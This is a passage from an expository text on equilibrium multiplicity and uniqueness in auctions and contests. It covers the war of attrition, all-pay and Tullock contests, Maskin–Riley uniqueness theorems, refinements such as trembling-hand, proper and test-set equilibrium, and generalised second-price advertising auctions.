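For some distributions, the free constant determines how often one bidder gives up at the start. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) explain in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that this happens, for instance, if the lowest possible value is above zero. Suppose every value is at least 1 and exceeds v with probability 1/v. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 quits immediately if her value is below 2, and bidder 2 never quits if his value is above 2. Each of these events has probability ½. Any other cut-off above 1 for bidder 1 gives another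 equilibrium.

### A rival who may never quit

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) studied firms leaving a declining industry and allowed that a firm might stay profitable forever, even with a competitor. Such a firm never leaves, and if there is some chance that either firm is of this type, the equilibrium is unique. Nalebuff and Riley apply the idea to animals that occasionally become enraged and fight to the death.

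Suppose each bidder has the same small chance ξ of being unable to quit. After a long wait, an ordinary bidder concludes that her rival is almost certainly unable to quit, so she leaves. This limits how long ordinary bidders stay, and the limit must be the same for both. If every ordinary type of bidder 1 had left by time 8, an ordinary bidder 2 still there would know that his rival would never quit, so he would have no reason to stay longer. The highest types on both sides must therefore quit at the same time, which fixes the constant. If the two values have the same distribution, the only solution is y₁ = y₂, however small ξ is. In the exponential example, K must be 1.

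Making the winner pay part of her own bid has the same effect. Amann and Leininger (1996) studied this rule in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions*. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that the two changes lead to the same equation linking y₁ to y₂. They state in their abstract that neither change works if values have no upper limit, but they withdraw this in a note in their appendix, where they conclude that the altered game has a unique equilibrium for every distribution they consider.

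Myatt analyses both of these changes for unequal bidders, along with a deadline T at which a coin toss awards the prize if neither bidder has quit. Each change leaves one equilibrium. As the change becomes negligible (ξ goes to zero, or T grows large), the weaker bidder almost always gives up immediately, even if her actual value is higher than her rival's.

Here, the weaker bidder is the one less likely to have extremely high values. A bidder can credibly threaten to hold out for a very long time only if she might value the prize enough to do so. The longer the threat, the more likely this is for the bidder with the heavier upper tail, relative to her rival. A bidder with a lower average value can therefore be the stronger one if her value is more uncertain. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, likewise finds that greater uncertainty about a player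 tends to make her stronger.

Myatt also calculates how quickly this happens. In one example the strong bidder's value is exponential with rate 1 and the weak bidder's with rate 1.5, so their average values are 1 and ⅔. Both bidders hold out until the deadline T if their values are above a threshold u*, which grows with T. Below u*, a weak bidder with value v quits at the same time as a strong bidder with value v√(v/u*). If T is 10, u* is about 3.7. A weak bidder with the median value of 0.46 then wins 15% of the time, although he has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than the strong bidder does. Solving the same equations for later deadlines gives him an 8.5% chance of winning at T = 100 and 2.7% at T = 10,000. Even a deadline 10,000 times the strong bidder's average value doesn't quite make the weak bidder quit instantly. Myatt accepts that anyone applying the model should therefore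 take the size of the perturbation seriously.

The selection can also depend on who is more likely to be stuck. Myatt gives both bidders the same chance to keep the results simple. Suppose instead that bidder 1 never quits with probability ξ₁ and bidder 2 with probability ξ₂, and that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Solving the first-order conditions and letting both probabilities shrink in a fixed ratio gives

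y₁/(1 − y₁) = (ξ₂/ξ₁) · y₂/(1 − y₂).

If bidder 1 has a one in a million chance of being stuck and bidder 2 has a two in a million chance, then bidder 1 with value ½ quits at the same time as bidder 2 with value ⅓. Every equilibrium in Nalebuff and Riley's family for uniform values corresponds to some ratio of these chances, so this argument can select any of them. A fixed ratio has less influence when one bidder's highest possible value exceeds the other's, because the limit is then still instant exit. For evenly matched bidders, the symmetric equilibrium follows only if we also assume that they are equally likely to be stuck.

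### All-pay auctions with known values

In an ordinary all-pay auction the winner pays her own bid, so she can't deter her rival with an arbitrarily high bid without paying for it. With two bidders whose values are known, the equilibrium is unique and both bid at random. If the losing bid were predictable, the winner would bid just above it. The loser would then do better to bid zero or to outbid her.

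Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, describe the full set of equilibria for any number of bidders. If two bidders have values v₁ > v₂, each bids at most v₂, and the probabilities that they bid no more than x are

G₁(x) = x/v₂ and G₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + x)/v₁.

With values 10 and 6, the strong bidder bids uniformly between 0 and 6. The weak bidder bids zero with probability 0.4 and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. If the strong bidder bids x, she wins with probability (4 + x)/10, so she earns 10(4 + x)/10 − x = 4 on average, whatever she bids in this range. The weak bidder earns 6(x/6) − x = 0 on average. The strong bidder wins 70% of the time, and the seller receives 4.8 on average.

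If a second weak bidder joins who also values the item at 6, the strong bidder cares only about the higher of her two rivals' bids. For her to be indifferent, this higher bid must be at most x with probability (4 + x)/10, but different pairs of strategies for the rivals can produce this distribution. One rival may always bid zero while the other bids as before. Or both may follow the same strategy, each bidding at most x with probability √((4 + x)/10). There is a continuum of equilibria between these extremes, in which one weak bidder bids either zero or more than some amount b, and b can be anything from 0 to 6.

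All these equilibria give the strong bidder 4 and the weak bidders nothing, but the seller's revenue varies. If the two weak bidders behave identically, the strong bidder bids a little less on average, and revenue falls from 4.8 to 4.64. If more bidders with value 6 join and all the weak bidders behave identically, revenue falls further, but never below about 4.44.

A continuum of equilibria also exists when three or more bidders tie for the highest value. Suppose three bidders all value the item at 1. In one equilibrium, the third bids zero half the time and otherwise bids more than ¼, while the other two randomize over bids between 0 and 1. The third has no reason to bid between 0 and ¼. A bid of 0.1, for example, would win with probability 0.04 and cost him 0.1. Every bidder's expected payoff is zero in all these equilibria, so expected revenue always equals the value of the prize, 1.

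| Example of values | Ties | Equilibria | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4 | none | one | 4.8 |
| 6, 6, 4 | two for the highest value | one | 6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | three for the highest value | continuum | 6 in all of them |
| 10, 6, 6 | two for the second-highest value | continuum | 4.64 to 4.8 |

These continua arise only when bidders' values tie exactly. If the third bidder in the last example valued the item at 5.99, he would always bid zero and the equilibrium would be unique. Exact ties are unlikely if the values come from separate sources, but can be natural to assume when one incumbent faces several identical challengers. Baye and colleagues give the example of a consumer group that lobbies against several firms seeking the same monopoly.

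Bidders may also care which equilibrium they play if one player's spending directly affects the others' payoffs. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) shows that with three or more players, different pairs may then compete in different equilibria while the rest stay out, and that payoffs generally depend on which pair competes.

### Tullock contests

In a Tullock contest, spending more raises a player's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Player i spends xᵢ and wins with probability

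aᵢxᵢʳ / (a₁x₁ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ),

where aᵢ is her productivity. The power r determines how strongly the contest rewards extra spending. If r is 1 and productivities are equal, the contest works like a lottery in which every unit of spending buys one ticket. As r grows without limit, it approaches an all-pay auction.

The equilibrium is unique if r is at most 1. Cornes and Hartley (2001) prove this in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* by working out what share of total spending each player would supply in equilibrium for a given total. In the lottery, a player who values the prize at V supplies a share of 1 − X/V when total spending is X, or nothing if X exceeds V. The shares must add up to 1, and because each positive share falls as X rises, they can do so at only one total. If two players value the prize at 10 and 6, X is 3.75. The strong player spends 2.34 and wins 62.5% of the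 time, and the weak player spends 1.41. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* that there are also proofs that players who keep adjusting towards their best responses converge on the equilibrium when r is at most 1.

When r is above 1, spending a little is hardly worthwhile, because the first units buy very little chance of winning. A player either makes a substantial effort or stays out, and which of these is better depends on who else takes part. For a prize worth 1 and r between 1 and 2, He and colleagues give the conditions under which a set of active players forms an equilibrium. An outsider stays out if the active players' combined output (the sum of their aᵢxᵢʳ) is at least

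aᵢ(r − 1)^(r−1) / rʳ.

An active player stays in as long as total output, including her own, is no more than r times this amount.

In a contest between three identical players with productivity 1 and r = 1.4, a player stays out if the others' combined output is at least 0.433. If two players are active, each spends 0.35 and earns 0.15 on average. Together they produce 0.46, so the third stays out, because any effort would lose her money on average. Spending 0.26, for example, would lose her about 0.012. If all three are active, each spends 0.311 and earns 0.022 on average. Any two of them produce only 0.39, so the third wants to take part. This contest therefore has four equilibria in which nobody randomises, one with all three players active and one for each of the three pairs.

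The excluded player need not be the least able. Two players with productivity 1 can keep out a third whose productivity is as high as 1.06, because their combined output of 0.46 still exceeds her entry threshold. If she and one of the others were already active, the remaining player would stay out instead. As in the war of attrition, a player who expects strong opposition gives up, so who is excluded can depend on what the players expect.

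There is less scope for several equilibria when a contest has only two players. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) considers a broad class of two-player contests in which each player bears the cost of her own effort. It shows that if such a contest has a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by making any change, it has no other equilibrium, even if the players are unequal. The result does not cover the war of attrition, because what the winner pays there depends on when the loser quits.

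If r is above 2 for every player, no equilibrium exists unless some player randomises. An active player would need more than half of total output to make her effort worthwhile, so at most one player could be active. A lone active player would cut her effort almost to nothing, and the others would then want to enter.

If many players have an r between 1 and 2, even finding out whether such an equilibrium exists can be extremely hard. With 30 of these players, there are over a billion possible sets of active players. He and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

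## When does an asymmetric auction have only one equilibrium?

A first-price auction with private values has only one equilibrium under fairly mild conditions, as long as nobody bids above their value. The bidders' best-response conditions form a pair of differential equations with many solutions, as in the war of attrition, but in a first-price auction only one of them satisfies the conditions on both the lowest and the highest bid.

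### Two equations and their end points

Bidder 1 is the strong bidder, bidder 2 is the weak bidder, and Fᵢ(v) is the probability that bidder i's value is below v. The inverse bid function φᵢ(b) gives the value at which bidder i bids b. If bidder 1 has value v and bids b, she wins when bidder 2's value is below φ₂(b), so her expected payoff is F₂(φ₂(b))·(v − b).

The logarithm of this payoff, ln F₂(φ₂(b)) + ln(v − b), peaks at the same bid. Its slope must be zero at the bid she actually makes, and the value at which she bids b is φ₁(b). Doing the same for bidder 2 gives

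d/db ln F₂(φ₂(b)) = 1/(φ₁(b) − b) and d/db ln F₁(φ₁(b)) = 1/(φ₂(b) − b).

The left side of each equation is the proportional gain in the chance of winning from a slightly higher bid, and the right side is the proportional loss of margin. For example, if a bidder would make 0.2 by winning, raising her bid by 0.01 reduces that margin by 5%, so in equilibrium it must raise her chance of winning by about 5%.

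Both bidders must have the same highest bid, b̄. If bidder 1 sometimes bid more than bidder 2 ever does, she could lower those bids and still be certain to win. So φ₁ and φ₂ equal the bidders' highest possible values at b̄.

If the bidders have the same lowest possible value, the lowest bid equals that value. If bidder 1's lowest value v₁ is higher than bidder 2's, the lowest winning bid (3 in Kaplan and Zamir's auction) is the b that maximises F₂(b)·(v₁ − b). This step relies on the ban on bids above value. With the ban, a strong bidder who bids b is certain to beat every weak type whose value is below b, which guarantees her a payoff of at least F₂(b)·(v₁ − b). She has no such guarantee in a non-standard equilibrium.

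### Values up to 1 and up to ½

Suppose the strong bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the weak bidder's is uniform between 0 and ½. Then F₁(v) = v and F₂(v) = 2v, and the equations become

φ₁′(φ₂ − b) = φ₁ and φ₂′(φ₁ − b) = φ₂.

Adding them shows that φ₁φ₂ − b(φ₁ + φ₂) does not change with b. It is zero at the lowest bid, where b and both values are zero. At the highest bid, b̄, the values are 1 and ½, so ½ − 1.5b̄ = 0 and b̄ = 1/3. Kaplan and Zamir (2007) use this step in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions* to solve every two-bidder auction with uniform values. They trace the solution for two bidders with the same lowest value to a 1967 paper by Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik.

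Eliminating φ₂ leaves a single equation, and its solutions are

φ₁(b) = 2b/(1 − kb²) and φ₂(b) = 2b/(1 + kb²)

for any constant k. They all start at zero, so the condition at the bottom doesn't determine k, just as it didn't determine K in the war of attrition. The condition at the top does, because φ₁(1/3) = 1 only if k = 3. Inverting the two functions gives the bids:

b₁(v) = (√(1 + 3v²) − 1)/(3v) and b₂(v) = (1 − √(1 − 3v²))/(3v).

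| Value | Strong bidder's bid | Weak bidder's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.131 |
| 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.284 | – |
| 1 | 0.333 | – |

Any other highest bid leads to a contradiction at lower bids. If it were 0.35, φ₁φ₂ − b(φ₁ + φ₂) would equal −0.025 at every bid, so the product of the bidders' margins, φ₁ − b and φ₂ − b, would be b² − 0.025. At a bid of about 0.158, one margin would be zero, so one bidder would be bidding their full value even though a lower bid would sometimes win at a profit. A highest bid of 0.35 would be right if the seller had set a minimum bid of about 0.158. If the highest bid were 0.3, both bidders would bid zero over a range of positive values. They would often tie at zero, and either could win all those ties by bidding slightly more.

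The weak bidder bids more than the strong bidder would at the same value. Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, explain this by starting from the symmetric rule, under which everyone bids half their value. A strong bidder with value 1 would then bid ½ against a rival who never bids more than ¼, so she can safely bid less. When the strong types lower their bids, those bids lie closer together, so a small increase in the weak bidder's bid overtakes more of them. He therefore bids more, and in equilibrium each bidder's highest bid is 1/3. Maskin and Riley prove that the weak bidder bids more aggressively whenever F₁(v)/F₂(v) rises with v. A slightly weaker condition is also sufficient, and it covers this example, where the ratio is constant up to ½.

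As a result, the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. A weak bidder with value 0.4 beats any strong bidder whose value is below about 0.55. The weak bidder wins a third of the time, although his value is higher only a quarter of the time. The seller earns 0.230 on average, compared with 0.208 in a second-price auction with truthful bidding.

### The uniqueness theorems

Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, prove that equilibrium is unique for two bidders whose private values are independent of each other. Each of their other assumptions does a particular job in the proof:

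| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Nobody bids above their value | It fixes the lowest winning bid |
| Values have an upper limit | There is a common highest bid at which both bidders' values are known |
| Each bidder has the lowest possible value with positive probability | ln Fᵢ is finite at the lowest winning bid |
| A bidder with a higher value is more willing to pay extra for a better chance of winning | Bids rise with value, and two different solutions move apart as the bid falls |

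The last assumption holds for bidders who are risk-neutral or risk-averse in the usual way.

The proof supposes that there are two equilibria, A and B, and that the highest bid is higher in A. Let pᵢ(b) = ln Fᵢ(φᵢ(b)), the logarithm of the probability that bidder i bids less than b. At B's highest bid, both logarithms are zero in B but negative in A, because both bidders sometimes bid more than that in A. A lower pᵢ means a lower φᵢ, and therefore a smaller margin φᵢ − b. The differential equations make the logarithms steeper when the margins are smaller, so as b falls, the logarithms fall faster in A than in B, and the gap widens all the way down to the lowest winning bid. But the lowest winning bid and the two logarithms at that bid are the same in every equilibrium, which contradicts the widening gap. The highest bids must therefore be equal, and a standard theorem on differential equations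 implies that only one solution has that highest bid.

This argument doesn't cover the example with values up to 1 and ½, because the lowest value there has probability zero. Both logarithms go to minus infinity at that value, so comparing them proves nothing. Maskin and Riley point out that a reserve price just above the lowest possible value solves the problem, because all types below it stay out and count as a single type with positive probability.

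*Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2006) covers the example without a reserve price. It assumes that every Fᵢ is strictly log-concave at the highest of the bidders' lowest possible values. This means that fᵢ/Fᵢ, the density divided by the cumulative probability, falls as the value rises from that point. For a uniform distribution starting at zero, the ratio is 1/v, so the condition holds. The condition is weak for any distribution that starts at that point, because ln Fᵢ rises from minus infinity and so must be extremely steep at first.

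With three or more bidders, it is less obvious that all of them have the same highest bid, because each needs to beat only the best of the others. Kirkegaard (2008), in *Asymmetric First Price Auctions*, gives a short proof that they do if their highest possible values are the same. Suppose Ann's highest bid is above Bob's. Bob could copy Ann's highest bid and be certain to win, so at the highest value he must earn at least as much as she does. But Ann could copy Bob's highest bid and win more often with it than he does, because it always beats Bob but doesn't always beat Ann. She must therefore earn more than he does, which is a contradiction. Maskin and Riley extend their theorem to any number of bidders by assuming that the bidders have the same highest value, and that bidders with equal values have the same preferences and don't become more risk-averse as their values rise.

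Maskin and Riley claim uniqueness only for bids at or above the lowest winning bid, which is enough to determine who wins and at what price. They limit the claim because lower bids can differ between equilibria. For example, if the weak bidder's value is between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's is between 3 and 4, the strong bidder always bids 1 and the weak bidder never wins. Maskin and Riley note that the weak bidder could then bid his value v, or v², or use any of a continuum of other bid functions.

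The example with values up to 1 and ½ doesn't need the ban on bids above value, because both bidders have the same lowest possible value. The upper limit on values may be harder to drop. Maskin and Riley conjecture that without it there is a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, even when all bidders' values come from the same distribution. With the limit, such bidders must all use the same bidding strategy, so none can profit from a reputation for aggressive bidding, as they could in the war of attrition.

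### All-pay auctions with private information

Amann and Leininger prove that an ordinary all-pay auction between two bidders also has a unique equilibrium if their values are independent and private. They assume that both values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and have smooth, positive densities f₁ and f₂. They don't need to rule out bids above a bidder's value, because in an all-pay auction such a bid loses money even if it wins, so bidding zero is always better.

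If bidder 1 has value v and bids b, her expected payoff is v·F₂(φ₂(b)) − b. Setting its slope to zero, and doing the same for bidder 2, gives

φ₁·f₂(φ₂)·φ₂′ = 1 and φ₂·f₁(φ₁)·φ₁′ = 1.

Let k(v) be the value at which bidder 2 makes the same bid as bidder 1 does at value v. Dividing one condition by the other eliminates the bid:

k′(v) = k·f₁(v) / (v·f₂(k)).

The bidders again have the same highest bid, so k(1) = 1, and only one solution satisfies this condition. The war of attrition leads to the same equation with an extra factor, (1 − F₂(k))/(1 − F₁(v)). With that factor, every solution approaches k = 1 as v approaches 1, so the condition no longer determines a unique solution.

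In one of Amann and Leininger's examples, F₁(v) = v⁵ and F₂(v) = v², as if the strong bidder's value were the highest of five uniform draws and the weak bidder's the highest of two. The solution is k(v) = 3/8 + 5v⁴/8, and both bidders bid about 0.72 when they have the highest possible value. Since k(0) = 3/8, the weak bidder bids nothing when his value is below 3/8, which happens 14% of the time. In a first-price auction he could keep bidding at these values, because a losing bid costs nothing.

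### Interdependent values

Equilibrium can remain unique when the item's worth to one bidder depends on what the other knows. In the second-price wallet game, any function h of the right kind gave an equilibrium. Suppose the same two bidders, with amounts x₁ and x₂ uniform between 0 and 1, compete for the total in a first-price auction. If bidder 1 raises her bid slightly above b, the extra cases she wins are those in which x₂ is about φ₂(b), so the item is then worth φ₁ + φ₂. The conditions for the two bidders are

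φ₂′(φ₁ + φ₂ − b) = φ₂ and φ₁′(φ₁ + φ₂ − b) = φ₁.

The two inverse bid functions therefore grow at the same proportional rate, so φ₁ = Cφ₂ for some constant C. Both equal 1 at the common highest bid, so C must be 1. The only solution that starts at zero is φ₁ = φ₂ = b, in which each bidder bids the amount in their own wallet. The highest bid is enough to determine the equilibrium here because only C was unknown, whereas in the second-price auction a whole function was left undetermined.

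Lizzeri and Persico (2000), in *Uniqueness and existence of equilibrium in auctions with a reserve price*, prove uniqueness for a broad class of two-bidder auctions with interdependent values, including first-price and all-pay auctions. If the bidders' private signals are independent, the equilibrium is the only one of any kind. If the signals are correlated, the theorem proves uniqueness only among equilibria in which a bidder never bids less after receiving a higher signal. Reny and Zamir (2002), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, show that at least one such equilibrium exists in first-price auctions with any number of asymmetric bidders, but their theorem does not establish whether there are others.

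### Entry costs

An entry cost can create several equilibria even if the bidding that follows has only one. Suppose two bidders, each with a value uniform between 0 and 1, must decide whether to pay 0.3 to enter a first-price auction. They decide before learning their values, and both see who has entered before bidding starts. A lone entrant gets the item for nothing and expects to gain 0.5. If both enter, each expects to gain only 1/6, less than the 0.3 it paid. So in one equilibrium only bidder 1 enters, and in another only bidder 2 does. In a third, each enters with probability 0.6.

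If bidder 2's value can't exceed ½, these alternatives disappear. Bidder 1 then expects to gain about 0.253 from the auction even if bidder 2 enters, while bidder 2 expects to gain only 0.25 even if bidder 1 stays out. Any entry cost high enough to keep bidder 1 out when bidder 2 enters would therefore keep bidder 2 out as well, so bidder 2 can never be the only entrant. Entry costs are thus most likely to create several equilibria when the bidders are evenly matched.

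### Learning when there is only one equilibrium

Suppose a researcher runs a learning algorithm a hundred times on the auction with values up to 1 and ½, and every run ends close to the bids in the table above. This is useful evidence that the algorithm can find the equilibrium, since a uniqueness theorem doesn't imply that learners will reach it. But the agreement between runs can't show that learning selects one equilibrium over another, because this auction has only one. Uniqueness is convenient for anyone who only wants to compute the equilibrium, because they don't have to look for others, as Lebrun points out in *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium*.

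Two runs can also produce different bid functions but the same outcome. If the weak bidder's value v lies between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's value lies between 3 and 4, the weak bidder might learn to bid v in one run and v² in another, but the strong bidder would win at a price of 1 in both. One therefore has to compare winners and prices as well as bid functions to tell whether the outcomes differ.

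In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, agreement could be more informative because the weak bidder's losing bids can support a continuum of outcomes, but only if the learners can bid above their values. If the software caps each bid at the bidder's value, it imposes the assumption that makes the outcome unique, so learners that reach equilibrium can only reach the outcome of Equilibrium 1.

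## Which refinements choose among the equilibria?

Capping every bid at the bidder's value in the software is itself a refinement. Economists have proposed many others, most of which keep only the equilibria that would survive if bidders occasionally made mistakes. These refinements differ in which mistakes are assumed to be likely, and in some auctions that assumption determines the winner or the price.

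### Undominated strategies

The weakest of the usual requirements is that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. It assumes only that a bidder never rules out any bid her rivals could make. It removes the equilibrium (0, 12) from the second-price auction with values 10 and 6, and every outcome of Kaplan and Zamir's auction except Equilibrium 1's. It does not remove the continuum of equilibria in the war of attrition or the wallet game.

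It also leaves a continuum of equilibria in a second-price auction where only one bidder knows what the item is worth. Abraham, Athey and colleagues (2016), in *Peaches, Lemons, and Cookies*, study this case because of online advertising, where one advertiser may recognise a web user from a cookie while the others know nothing about the user. Suppose the item is worth the same to both bidders, and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The informed bidder's dominant strategy is to bid the item's value. The uninformed bidder earns nothing from any bid b between 0 and 1, because he gets the item for free when it is worthless, and either loses or pays 1 for it when it is worth 1. The seller receives b when the item is worth 1 and nothing otherwise, so expected revenue is b/2, which ranges from 0 to the item's expected value of 0.5.

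None of these bids is dominated. For example, a bid of 0.6 would do better than 0.3 if the informed bidder bid only 0.45 for a valuable item, because it would win the item at a profit. It would do worse than 0.3 if she bid 0.45 for a worthless item, because it would win at a loss.

The requirement can also be hard to meet. In the first-price version of the 10-and-6 auction, an equilibrium satisfies it only if the weak bidder randomises, for example by bidding uniformly at random between 5 and 6 while the strong bidder always bids 6. In a monotone equilibrium, higher types never choose lower actions. He, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, construct a game that meets the standard conditions for such an equilibrium to exist, but every monotone equilibrium of the game involves dominated actions.

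### Trembling hands

Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection in 1975. Suppose every player intends to follow the equilibrium but has a tiny chance of choosing any other action by mistake. The equilibrium is perfect if, for some sequence of such mistakes with probabilities shrinking to zero, every player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response throughout the sequence.

He, Sun and Xu illustrate this with an auction much like Kaplan and Zamir's. The weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 5, the strong bidder's is uniform between 7 and 8, bids are whole numbers, and a coin toss settles ties. In one equilibrium, the weak bidder always bids 5 and the strong bidder always bids 6. But if there is even a small chance that the strong bidder bids any given amount by mistake, the weak bidder does better to bid 0 than 5. The weak bidder would sometimes win a tie at 0 and get the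 item for nothing, but could never make a profit by winning at 5.

Here perfection rules out the same equilibria as weak dominance. This is true in every finite two-player game, where an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. With three or more players, perfection can rule out more equilibria, because everyone must respond to the same mistakes and the players' mistakes must be independent.

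Perfection therefore rules out no further equilibria in the auction with one informed bidder. Suppose bids are multiples of 0.1, and the informed bidder's most likely mistakes are to bid 0.5 for a worthless item and 0.3 for a valuable one. The uninformed bidder's best bid is then 0.4, because it wins the valuable item at 0.3 and avoids paying 0.5 for the worthless one. Similar mistakes support any other bid from 0 to 1.

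Selten's definition requires every action to have positive probability, which is impossible when bids can take any value in an interval. Simon and Stinchcombe (1995), in *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games*, offer three replacements. In two, players tremble in the infinite game itself, giving every range of actions some probability. The strong version puts most of the probability on exact best responses, and the weak version puts it on actions close to them. The third approach finds the perfect equilibria of games with finitely many actions and takes their limits as more actions are allowed.

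The approaches can give different results, and an equilibrium they select can include a weakly dominated bid. In the first-price version of the 10-and-6 auction, no equilibrium satisfies a direct extension of Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium. The strong bidder will bid less than 6 unless some of the weak bidder's bids reach 6 or come arbitrarily close to it. But if the strong bidder might bid anything by mistake, the weak bidder would earn more from a lower bid, because bids that close to 6 earn next to nothing even if they win. *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (2012) notes that such equilibria may not exist even in a first-price auction with one item and two bidders. If bids must be in whole cents, it is a perfect equilibrium for both to bid 5.99, and these bids approach 6 as the increment shrinks. The limit is a sensible prediction, but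 the weak bidder's bid of 6 is weakly dominated. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025), which covers games with discontinuous payoffs, therefore requires "limit undominatedness", which allows strategies that are limits of undominated ones.

Bajoori, Flesch and Vermeulen, in *Perfect equilibrium and compact action spaces*, find examples that they regard as a severe critique of taking limits of finite games, and propose an improved version of the approach. However, He, Sun and Xu prove that ordinary first-price and all-pay auctions with continuous bids have at least one equilibrium that is both monotone and perfect, even if the bidders' types are positively related. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, such an equilibrium must have the outcome of Equilibrium 1, because any other outcome requires some type to bid above its value.

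### Proper equilibrium

Perfection allows any mistake to be as likely as any other. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), players instead take more care to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoffs more. If one action would earn a player less than another, the player must choose it with at most ε times the probability of the better one, and ε shrinks to zero. Even a slightly worse mistake is therefore far less likely. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium.

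This removes most of the bids that perfection allowed the uninformed bidder. When the item is worthless, the informed bidder loses more by bidding 0.5 than by bidding 0.4, so he is far less likely to bid 0.5. When the item is worth 1, bidding 0.4 is the worse mistake because it wins less often. If the uninformed bidder gains by raising his bid from 0.4 to 0.5, the extra bargains must be worth more to him than he loses on the extra worthless items. At the next step up, bargains are more likely and worthless items less likely, so he gains by raising his bid again, and so on up to 1. If the first step isn't profitable, he does better by bidding 0. Milgrom and Mollner (2018) prove in the *Supplement to “Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games”* that only the bids 0 and 1 survive, provided the informed bidder's two types count as separate players.

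Proper equilibrium restricts how likely a player's mistakes are relative to that player's other mistakes, but not relative to other players' mistakes. This makes no difference with two players, because each has only one rival. With three, a bidder may have one rival who might bid less than expected and another who might bid more, and her best bid can depend on which mistake is more likely.

### The test set

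Milgrom and Mollner designed test-set equilibrium for this situation. A bidder considers the possibility that one rival, and only one, departs from equilibrium, and that this rival switches to another bid that is also a best response. Let σ be the equilibrium, σ₋ₙ the strategies of everyone except player n, and BRₙ(σ₋ₙ) the set of player n's best responses. The test set is

T(σ) = ⋃ₙ {(sₙ, σ₋ₙ) : sₙ ∈ BRₙ(σ₋ₙ)}.

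The symbol ⋃ₙ means that the set collects these profiles for every player n. A test-set equilibrium has to meet three conditions:

1. σ is a Nash equilibrium.
2. Nobody's strategy is weakly dominated in the whole game.
3. Nobody's strategy is weakly dominated within T(σ), which means that no alternative does at least as well against every profile in T(σ) and better against some.

To justify the assumption, Milgrom and Mollner suppose that a consultant recommends a bid and a senior manager can replace it at a small cost. If the consultant mistakenly recommends a different best response, the manager leaves it alone, because replacing it would gain nothing. If the consultant recommends a bid that would lose money, the manager corrects it, so such a bid gets through only if both of them err. If the cost of review is small enough and double errors are much rarer than single ones, the equilibria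 that survive are exactly the test-set equilibria.

In finite games with two players, every proper equilibrium is a test-set equilibrium and every test-set equilibrium is perfect. In the auction with one informed bidder, the test-set refinement again leaves only two bids for the uninformed bidder, 0 and 1. If he bids 0.4, the informed bidder's best responses are to bid anything below 0.4 for a worthless item and anything above 0.4 for a valuable one. Lowering his bid to 0 would keep him from paying, say, 0.2 for a worthless item. He would not miss any bargains, because within the test set she never bids below 0.4 for a valuable item. So 0 dominates 0.4 within the test set, and similar arguments rule out every other bid except 0 and 1.

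### Advertising slots

The test set has more effect in the generalised second-price auction, which search engines popularised. Advertisers bid an amount per click for several slots on a results page. The highest bidder gets the slot with the most clicks, the second-highest gets the next, and so on, and for every click advertisers pay the bid just below their own. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that these auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

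With more than one slot, bidding one's value per click is no longer a dominant strategy, because an advertiser may prefer fewer clicks at a much lower price. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and two slots receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If everyone bids their value, the first advertiser earns 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour. If she bids $3 instead, she gets the second slot and earns 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592.

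Milgrom and Mollner use a smaller example. Ann, Bob and Carl value a click at 3, 2 and 1, and three slots receive 4, 2 and 1 clicks. The lowest bidder pays nothing for the last slot. If nobody makes a weakly dominated bid, revenue in equilibrium can be anything from 5 to 10. Three of the equilibria are:

| Bids by Ann, Bob and Carl | Payoffs | Revenue | Locally envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 8, 3, 1 | 5 | no |
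| 2, 1.25, 0.5 | 7, 3, 1 | 6 | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 10 | yes |

Edelman and colleagues narrow the set by requiring an equilibrium to be locally envy-free, so that no advertiser would prefer the slot just above at the price its occupant pays. They argue that advertisers can change their bids at any time. In the first row, Bob earns 3 from the second slot but would earn 4(2 − 1) = 4 from Ann's slot at her price. He can raise his bid to just below hers, which makes her pay more without changing what he pays. If she retaliates by bidding slightly less than he does, they swap slots, which leaves him better off provided he raised his bid only a little. Bidding would therefore not settle at the first row.

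In a locally envy-free equilibrium of this auction, revenue is at least 6, the amount the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would raise. Under that mechanism, everyone bids truthfully, and each advertiser pays the value of the clicks that the others lose because of her presence. Without Ann, Bob would get two more clicks, worth 2 each to him, and Carl would get one more, worth 1 to him, so Ann would pay 5. Bob would pay 1. Edelman and colleagues prove in general that no locally envy-free equilibrium raises less than this mechanism.

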